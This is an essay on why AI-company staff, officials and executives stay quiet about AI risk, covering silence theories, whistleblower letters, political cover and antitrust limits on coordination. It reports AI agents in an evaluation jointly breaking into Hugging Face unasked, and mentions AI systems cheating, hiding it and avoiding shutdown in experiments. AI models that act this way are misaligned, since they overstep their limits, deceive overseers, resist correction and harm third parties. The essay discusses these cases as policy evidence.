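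AI may matter more to voters than this. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or running short of money. But people don't necessarily vote on what they fear most. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the administration and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough. It isn't clear whom they would punish, though. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

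The political scientist Matt Levendusky, who worked on the Annenberg survey, sees an opportunity in this for whichever party convinces voters that it has the right approach. He says "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do." If politicians are waiting for voters to show that they care, both could wait for a long time even if both judge correctly how worried everyone is. Voters may also have given up. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans expected companies to build AI as capable as human experts with minimal safeguards.

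One more poll showing that 65% of voters want regulation would do little to persuade a legislator who thinks AI is a low priority for them. If a colleague lost a primary to someone who campaigned on AI, that would show that the issue can affect how people vote, which such polls leave out, and every other member of Congress would hear about it the same night.

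## Silence about risk inside AI companies

Legislators mostly learn about dangerous AI systems secondhand. Employees of the companies that build them can see the danger first, and if they keep quiet, everyone else has less information. Two older theories explain how a whole group can fall silent, one by the influence of bosses and the other by the influence of peers.

### Learning not to speak at work

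Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, used that term for the widespread withholding of concerns by employees who expect speaking up to be useless or costly. Their explanation starts with managers. Most people dislike criticism, and managers find it especially threatening and easy to dismiss when it comes from below. Many managers also hold beliefs that they seldom state:

- Employees are out for themselves.
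- Management knows best.
- Agreement is a sign of health, and dissent is something to avoid.

Managers who think this way rarely survey their staff or involve them in decisions, and they interpret objections as resistance to change. Employees then work out together what happens to people who speak up, often from secondhand stories. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* gives the example of someone who dissents and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Colleagues may decide, rightly or wrongly, that the dissent was the reason, and soon everybody has heard that the company punishes critics.

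Keeping quiet about problems at work seems to be common. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* summarizes a 2003 study in which Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from different industries. Of those employees, 85% were familiar with this kind of silence. The 2000 paper proposes a model but doesn't test it.

Organizational silence doesn't require pluralistic ignorance. Morrison and Milliken compare it to a company whose chief executive wears no clothes. The employees all know, and they whisper about it behind closed doors, so they would learn nothing new about each other from a poll. To speak up, they need a reason to think that the boss will listen, or at least won't punish them.

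### Judging which way opinion is moving

In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, in *The Spiral of Silence*, put the pressure among equals. Her theory has four steps:

1. People are afraid of being isolated, often more than they are of being wrong.
2. They therefore keep track of which opinions are common and which are gaining ground, with what she called a "quasi-statistical organ."
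3. People who think their side is losing become less willing to speak in public, and those who think they are winning become more willing.
4. Everyone now hears the second group more often and overestimates its size, so more of the first group fall silent.

In this theory, people's willingness to speak depends more on where they expect opinion to go than on where it stands now. A minority can therefore speak up more than the majority if both expect the minority's view to win.

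Noelle-Neumann asked West Germans to imagine a long train journey and say whether they would discuss a controversial subject with the other passengers. In 1972, among people who expected the country to become socialist, 53% of those who welcomed this said they would, compared with 28% of those who feared it, although the fearful group was larger. The gap remained both among people who were interested in politics and among those who weren't. But on two other subjects, minorities of 17% to 25% were at least as willing to talk as the majority. She suggested that a long struggle can reduce a losing side to a hard core used to being isolated.

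People risk nothing by saying they would speak up on an imaginary train, and later research has found a modest effect. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between thinking that others agree and expressing a political opinion. If half of a group thought others agreed with them and half of the group spoke up, this correlation would mean that 55% of those who thought others agreed spoke up, compared with 45% of the rest.

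The largest effect, a correlation of 0.34, came from conversations with family, friends or neighbors about issues that people meet in their own lives. In the same imaginary group, 33% of the people who felt outnumbered would talk, compared with 67% of the others. A research team that eats lunch together every day may be closer to this case than to a train full of strangers. But since a third of the people who felt outnumbered would still talk, the spiral is unlikely to silence a company of thousands by itself.

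### Contracts that hid themselves

The clearest case of enforced silence in the AI industry involved neither mechanism. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade employees to mention that it existed. Within days Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

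Outsiders who heard no complaints from people leaving OpenAI could easily have concluded that those people had none. The secrecy of the contract made that mistake more likely, because outsiders didn't know that former employees had a contractual reason to stay quiet.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism, set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with boards and regulators, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. Six of the eight former employees signed by name, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The rest signed anonymously. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the signatories were more worried about their employers than about looking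 foolish to the public.

The letter also said that whistleblower laws are inadequate because they mostly protect people who report something illegal, while many of the risks from AI are not yet regulated. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, fills part of this gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and it doesn't protect them if they go to a journalist. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees more broadly.

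### From thirteen signatures to more than a thousand

Two years after the "Right to Warn" letter, signing a statement about AI risk had become much more ordinary. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. On July 28, the day the statement came out, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 employees of AI companies in a copy of the list of signers, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The total later passed 1,300.

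Some organizers and signers of such letters said they wanted to create common knowledge. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. In February, staff at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter urging their employers to reject Pentagon demands to use their models for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. The letter accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand," according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

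| Letter | Signers | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn," June 2024, current employees only | 5 | 80% |
| Letter on Pentagon demands, February 2026 | Over 450 | About 50% |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 | 24% |

The figures for the Pentagon letter come from Engadget. The letters asked for different things, so the last column doesn't necessarily show that fear has declined. The 2024 letter criticized the signers' employers. *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, so OpenAI employees who signed were agreeing with their boss. It is perhaps more surprising that 267 people still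 withheld their names, though some may simply value their privacy.

Signatures from Google's staff offer a rough check on whether fear of signing kept people silent. Almost 400 employees signed the Pentagon letter, about twice as many as the 191 who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the end of its first day. Many were evidently willing to sign a letter about AI, at least anonymously, when they cared about its subject. Some of those who did not sign the July statement may have been less concerned about automated AI research, or may never have seen the statement.

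### Leaving, staying and getting fired

Other employees have spoken as they left. Like Dana in the group of ten researchers, people who are leaving have less to lose. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week of each other in February 2026. In October, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had left and published his criticism in The Atlantic.

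The most informative resignation was Jacob Coxon's. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* while at Anthropic, and left in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that two employees who were staying at Anthropic then publicly backed some of his claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

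This is hard to reconcile with the idea that worry about AI is embarrassing at Anthropic. If Marks is right about seniority, worry may help a career there, or at least not harm it. But he was giving an impression, and junior employees may not tell a team leader everything. Coxon thought OpenAI was different, writing that its staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." If he was right, they lacked concern rather than hiding it.

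OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. According to the German report *OpenAI kann KI nicht allein sicher machen* (2026), the company accused them of passing on confidential information. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers denied leaking to the press and said they had dealt with outside safety organizations as their jobs required. They said the company was still writing its rules for such contacts while they were investigating a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents.

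Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but that may not matter much for the people still working at the company. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. As with Morrison and Milliken's missed promotion, but on a larger scale, employees could become more afraid than the facts justify, even if the company had good reasons. The letter is also evidence that employees were not silent before, since its writers say that until that week they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly.

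### Should safety researchers call for a stop?

In a 2025 debate on LessWrong, Bagiński and Buteau argued in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that people who had joined AI companies to make AI safer should say so publicly if they thought the race between those companies was unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on AGI.

Nanda declined to take a public stance, in an exchange with Nate Soares in the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. He did not think a ban was politically feasible, or that alignment was so hard that only a ban could work. He also expected public advocacy either to go unnoticed or to annoy the people inside the company whom he hoped to influence. He wrote that he would be shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of employees at AI companies publicly asked for all the companies to be shut down. He reminded readers who might suspect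 him of corruption that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis."

Soares replied that policymakers look to the companies to learn whether the danger is real. They hear that there are risks, but they don't hear researchers ask the world to stop everyone, including their own employer. Several elected officials had taken this as a sign that the researchers didn't mean it. He thought even a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

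They came closest to agreement on speech inside the company. Nanda favored internal memos and company chat channels, and Soares accepted that these might do more good than a public statement for a little-known researcher. They disagreed about podcasts. Nanda said that a company may want to approve what its staff say to the media, and that someone who causes trouble will probably lose permission to appear again. He regarded this as normal corporate caution. Soares thought that a researcher who can talk cheerfully about technical work, but can't add that the whole situation is crazy, ends up misleading the public.

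Nanda's record supports his claim that he disagreed and was not simply afraid. He signed the 2024 letter by name, when every other current employee who signed it did so anonymously, and he later signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But another participant, who had worked at OpenAI, remembered feeling a vague fear of talking publicly there, even when being fired would hardly have mattered. In hindsight there was often nothing specific to be afraid of, and a public signal might relieve that sort of fear.

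An Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable gave a third kind of answer. This person supported a global moratorium lasting decades, regularly said so at work and found that this did them little social harm. They would probably quit if they believed that large fractions of staff at other companies felt the same way, but they didn't believe it. In this case a second-order belief did keep someone from acting, but the belief was about strangers at rival companies and may have been correct, and embarrassment played no part.

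### What an alarm would lift

People who keep quiet about AI risk at work can have several reasons at once, and a public alarm affects them differently.

| Reason for silence | Would an alarm remove it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| A contract forbids criticism | No | A release by the company, or a law |
| Confidential information | No | Protected channels to regulators |
| Shares in the company | Hardly | Selling them |
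| Loyalty, or a wish to keep influence | Partly, if many colleagues speak together | An employer that welcomes criticism |
| Fear of seeming alarmist | Yes | Respected colleagues who speak first |
| Lack of concern | Only if it also provides evidence | Better evidence |

Equity has become a bigger consideration since OpenAI withdrew its exit agreements. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a scandal cut the price by a tenth. That prospect can make the employee hesitate to speak about risks, even without a contract forbidding it. But employees who can sell their shares no longer depend on the company's goodwill to cash out.

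Hubinger could tell the world that AI might kill everyone, but an employee who describes what an unreleased model did in last week's tests may be breaching a confidentiality agreement. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who thought that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Employees can now express general worry easily, but they still have difficulty publishing the details that could persuade a skeptic. On the evidence view, withholding those details is a more serious loss than silence about general worry would be.

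Some people still stay silent for fear of seeming alarmist. The AI workers in Mousicos's report kept quiet in meetings to protect their reputations, and a junior employee may also echo whatever the senior people say, which is known as reputational herding. But this fear is only one of the reasons for silence in the table, and the events of 2026 suggest that it is not the biggest.

### Concern that everybody knows about

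The leaders of these companies have expressed their concern publicly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. An employee whose boss says in public that the technology could end in catastrophe is unlikely to think that nobody else at work has considered it.

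Another explanation for why the work continues, given in the statement, is that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Coxon and Marks both said much the same about Anthropic. Whether more common knowledge would help depends on what kind of game, in the game-theory sense, the companies are playing.

Suppose each of two companies gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A company that slows alone gets 0, and one that races while its rival slows gets x. If q is the chance that the rival slows, slowing down is the better choice when

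3q > xq + (1 − q)

If x is 2, a company should slow down whenever q is above one half. Each company then prefers to slow down if the other does, and a public statement by both leaders could be enough to make that happen. If x is 4, no value of q justifies slowing down. Racing is better for each company whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two leaders could still race even if each were certain that the other was afraid.

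The value of x depends on how much a company would gain by winning and how likely it thinks the winner is to lose control of the result. Evidence could lower x by convincing a company's leader that racing ahead would probably end in disaster. Inspections and penalties could also lower it by making it hard to profit from cheating. Coxon's former colleagues did not dispute the danger when he left. Ten days before he resigned, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

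## Public warnings as political cover for officials and executives

A minister who privately believes that AI is dangerous may still do nothing. Any rule she proposes will cost somebody money, and if nothing goes wrong, people will ask why she bothered. Political cover is a public fact, endorsement or event that lets an official act without bearing the blame alone. If officials hold back for lack of cover, a public warning could get them to act without changing anybody's mind about AI.

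### Avoiding blame

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters, who are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, pass decisions to someone else, find scapegoats, or back a position once it is gaining support.

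Precautions are especially risky for a politician, because a disaster that a rule prevents looks exactly like one that was never going to happen. Suppose the minister gets blame b for imposing a rule, whether or not it was needed, and blame d if she does nothing and a disaster follows. She thinks the disaster has probability p and that the rule would prevent it. If she cares only about blame, she acts when

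pd > b

which means when p is above b/d. Now suppose a respected institute endorses the rule, which halves the blame for imposing it. If the institute also warns the public that a disaster may be coming, the blame for doing nothing doubles.

| | b | d | She acts if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| The institute endorses the rule | 0.5 | 4 | 12.5% |
| The institute also warns of the disaster | 0.5 | 8 | 6.25% |

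If she puts the chance of disaster at 10%, she acts only in the last case. But she would act without any endorsement if new evidence raised her estimate above 25%. A real warning from a respected institute would probably change all three numbers.

For political cover, the minister only needs a warning she can point to when critics attack her, like Grace's buyer who chooses IBM. This differs slightly from the permission Yudkowsky had in mind, because she can use cover even if she isn't embarrassed about her worry or wrong about what her colleagues think. The warning does have to be public, since a secret briefing won't protect her from critics, and nobody can blame her for ignoring a briefing they don't know about.

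Politicians may overestimate how much cover they need. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, by Miller and Reeves, reports experiments in which leaders who accepted blame in a crisis did better with the public than leaders who deflected it, because people thought more highly of their leadership. This finding may not apply to a minister who imposes a rule that looks pointless, since there is no crisis to take responsibility for.

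American political consultants have a related term, "permission structure". TPM's *Obama’s ‘Permission Structure’* describes how Barack Obama's strategist David Axelrod used the idea when he worked for Michael White, a Black candidate for mayor of Cleveland. Axelrod thought some white voters needed a permission structure before they would consider White, and an endorsement from the city's daily newspaper provided one. White won 81% of the vote in the city's white wards. The endorsement may have made voters less worried about what their neighbors would think, but it may also have convinced them he would be a good mayor.

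Obama used the phrase in 2013 about Republicans in Congress who he suspected privately wanted a budget compromise but feared losing their primaries. He planned to stay in the background while senators from both parties negotiated. Senator Pat Toomey had just explained that some Republicans opposed a gun bill because they "did not want to be seen helping the president". An endorsement from the wrong person can therefore remove political cover. A warning about AI from a company that sells it might have this effect on officials who distrust the company.

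### Worried in private

Nate Soares thinks officials are often more worried about AI than the people who advise them dare to sound. In the 2025 MIRI post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner with an elected official. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they were worried superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and that the process could start within three years.

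His other evidence came from asking people to endorse the book he had written with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five strongly praised the book, and a sixth gave a qualified statement. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none had yet agreed to do so in public.

Those members of Congress are the post's best evidence of hidden concern, but private praise carries no risk, and people have told Soares that officials were probably saying what their supporters wanted to hear. A member might also worry about AI without wanting to endorse a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. And officials who agree to dinner with Soares are probably more interested in the subject than most officials.

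Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose tougher rules. After the governor vetoed it, one drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that it had been too timid. His reason was that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance still described regulation as a threat to an ordinary industry. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

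Commenters on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* disputed several of Soares's points. One warned that people feel insulted when a speaker treats a contested claim as obvious, and doubted that a tougher bill would have won over anyone who opposed the milder one. Soares recalled thinking that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation.

The same commenter thought that politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable, which is the evidence view. Soares replied that congressional staff had surprised him with their interest as early as the summer of 2023. He added that stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it, and experiments in which they avoided shutdown, had contributed at least as much as new capabilities. But those stories and experiments are also evidence, so his reply supports the permission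 view only a little.

Another commenter had a different reason for not simply telling officials that AI development should stop. This person worried that a movement to stop AI could make things much worse, and compared it to the Iranian leftists who confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime. Someone who speaks cautiously for this reason isn't waiting for permission to be more direct.

### A statement with surprising names

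In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A Future of Life Institute statement published in October 2025 went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

The 2025 statement is the closest of the recent cases to a public signal without new evidence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, but people who followed the subject already knew their views. The more surprising signers included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. Neither is an expert on AI, so their signatures were little evidence about the danger. But a Republican who wanted to support a ban could now point to Bannon, and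 a Democrat could point to Rice.

No government has adopted the ban. This counts slightly against the idea that officials were only waiting for respectable people to support it too. But a ban is a lot to ask for, and the statement may have had smaller effects. Bannon and Rice were also out of office, so their signatures couldn't show a sitting senator that it was safe to sign.

Some officials had already acted without this cover. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require tests of advanced AI for signs that it might escape human control. One advocate counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. AI also improved a lot over those years, so the count doesn't show whether the statement contributed.

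### Cover for the wrong risk

The head of a think tank that lobbies policymakers about AI was more pessimistic than Soares in a mid-2026 post, *The bottleneck is political will, not research*. According to the post, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had opened a brief window of attention, but policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. Anthropic's Mythos model had got ministers' advisers interested in AI-assisted hacking, but in meetings with the think tank's head their interest went no further, and some asked whether it was all hype.

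Better evidence of one danger gives officials little cover for dealing with another. A minister can cite a model's skill at hacking to justify spending on cyber defense, but she would find it much harder to justify a treaty on superintelligence that way, even if she privately thought both were needed.

The author doubted that most policymakers had any private worry to hide, and estimated that a majority of the 100 to 1,000 most influential ones had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Of the 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI, one contained the word "takeover", fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risk, and about 7% raised loss of control in a broader sense.

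If this is right, cover would do little for most officials, because they don't yet want to do anything that needs it. Soares had the opposite impression, but he and the post's author were both generalizing from their own meetings. Soares met mostly American officials, while the post's author worked in Europe and international bodies, and thought national legislatures were somewhat further along. The author also acknowledged a conflict of interest, since their think tank does the kind of work the post asks funders to support.

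The post gives a clearer example of concealment among advocates. About ten civil society organizations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. They didn't name any specific risk because they feared that officials who disagreed about it would stop reading. The groups knew one another's views, so there was no pluralistic ignorance among them, but they were guessing about officials, and guessed wrong if Soares is right. Officials who read the submission could easily have concluded that the groups weren't especially worried.

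### A warning shot and a lawsuit

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On November 16, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

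The break-in provided much more evidence than a statement does. Anyone who had thought that AI agents would not cooperate in an attack nobody had asked for now had a reason to reconsider. The break-in also gave officials political cover, because OpenAI had used the language of people who warn about AI. After that, a legislator could call the incident a warning shot with little risk of looking hysterical. Officials would therefore become more active whether warnings work by providing evidence or by providing cover, so California's lawsuit can't show which view is right.

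Both views also leave out the legal grounds for the lawsuit. A state can't easily sue a company because experts think there is a 5% chance of disaster, but it can sue over an attack that has already happened. California's lawyers could have been worried about AI for years, and comfortable saying so, without having a case.

Earlier warnings may help such a case, since a company will find it harder to call an accident unforeseeable if its own staff had publicly predicted something similar. Public warnings therefore raise d for companies as well as for the minister. But this also gives companies a reason to say less. If lawyers start quoting the phrase "warning shot" in court, the next company with a serious incident may describe it in duller words, which would tell the public less.

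### A prime minister's sources

On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a committee of MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of the exchange. Burnham said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, and he mentioned many other people. He quoted a letter from the government's AI Security Institute and said some people at the leading AI companies thought intervention was needed. He credited Rishi Sunak, a former prime minister from the rival Conservative Party, with founding the institute. He borrowed the word "guardrails" from President Trump and added that the King was also convening work on AI.

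Some of the evidence Burnham presented was new, at least to most of his listeners. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, the institute's leaders wrote that no known method ensures that an AI model consistently does what its developers intend. They also reported that OpenAI had valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, not counting shares. Burnham told MPs that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That evidence concerns hackers, but his main warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction.

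The letter can't have put AI on Burnham's agenda. It was dated November 29, and he had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on November 28, and that he asked the institute to publish its letter. So he seems to have heard the worrying news in private and then made sure the public could see its source.

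A politician seeking cover would do this, but so would a prime minister who had learned something alarming and thought Parliament should know. The institute's earlier private advice would help show which explanation is right. If it had given ministers equally strong warnings in the summer, and they acted only when they could cite a public letter, they had probably been waiting for cover. If its private warnings had become much stronger by November, new evidence would explain the timing better.

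Even with all this support, Burnham said that it was not "all doom" and that he didn't wish to be alarmist, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. He also called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July.

Burnham announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek a G20 agreement called the Manchester Compact. The compact would cover human control, public benefit, openness about risks and independent checks on developers. It is too early to tell whether other governments will follow him.

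Officials could count the same warning several times. The institute relied partly on figures from AI companies, Burnham relied on the institute and on conversations with the companies, and the companies can now cite Burnham. A foreign minister who hears from all three might think three independent sources agree. This resembles an information cascade, and the best protection is for the institute to publish the evidence it collected itself.

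### Limits that rivals could share

Executives need cover from investors and directors, who may blame them for falling behind. On the day Burnham spoke, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

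An executive who slows down alone has to explain why a rival is now ahead, but has much less to explain if every company has accepted the same limit. The proposal contained little new evidence of danger, but rivals could learn from it that OpenAI might accept a limit if they did. This matters unless the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do.

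The companies would also have to agree on what to limit. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This training can make a model much better at tasks without improving how well it predicts text.

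Kaplan's reply shows that a public commitment can be far from a usable agreement. Both companies had now said they were interested in limits, and each knew the other had said so, yet they disagreed about what a limit would mean. A company that sincerely wanted an agreement would raise problems like these early, but so would one that wanted credit for being willing and preferred not to be bound.

### When common knowledge looks like collusion

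Suppose two airlines would both earn more if they raised their fares, but neither wants to do it alone. If the head of one says publicly that it would raise fares if its rival did, the statement creates common knowledge between them, and they can coordinate without meeting in secret. An AI executive who says "we would slow down if the others did" creates common knowledge among rivals in the same way.

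American antitrust enforcers and courts are suspicious of such signals. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines, accusing them of using a shared fare database to negotiate price increases, and the airlines settled. Courts can find an illegal agreement without a written contract, but they need more evidence than similar behavior by rivals. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

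On September 18, 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The companies could reply that they kept training more powerful models, which would be odd if they had agreed to slow down.

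Even if the subscribers lose, the case may make executives more careful. A vague remark that the industry should take its time is fairly safe but gives rivals almost nothing to rely on. A precise promise, with a date, a limit and a condition about what others must do, is far more useful both to rivals and to someone trying to prove an agreement. An executive who says nothing may be following legal advice, and outsiders could mistake the silence for a lack of concern, as they could with the former OpenAI employees whose contracts forbade criticism.

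Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance from regulators. Such guidance would help companies that are afraid of the law, but it could also stop them from using the law as an excuse for inaction.

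Companies can avoid much of the antitrust problem by asking the government to impose limits on all of them, because American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition. *Pacing the Frontier* took this approach by addressing the US government. A legal limit would also give each executive complete cover with investors, who can't reasonably blame a company for obeying the law. But before imposing a limit, officials may want the companies to say publicly that they would accept it.
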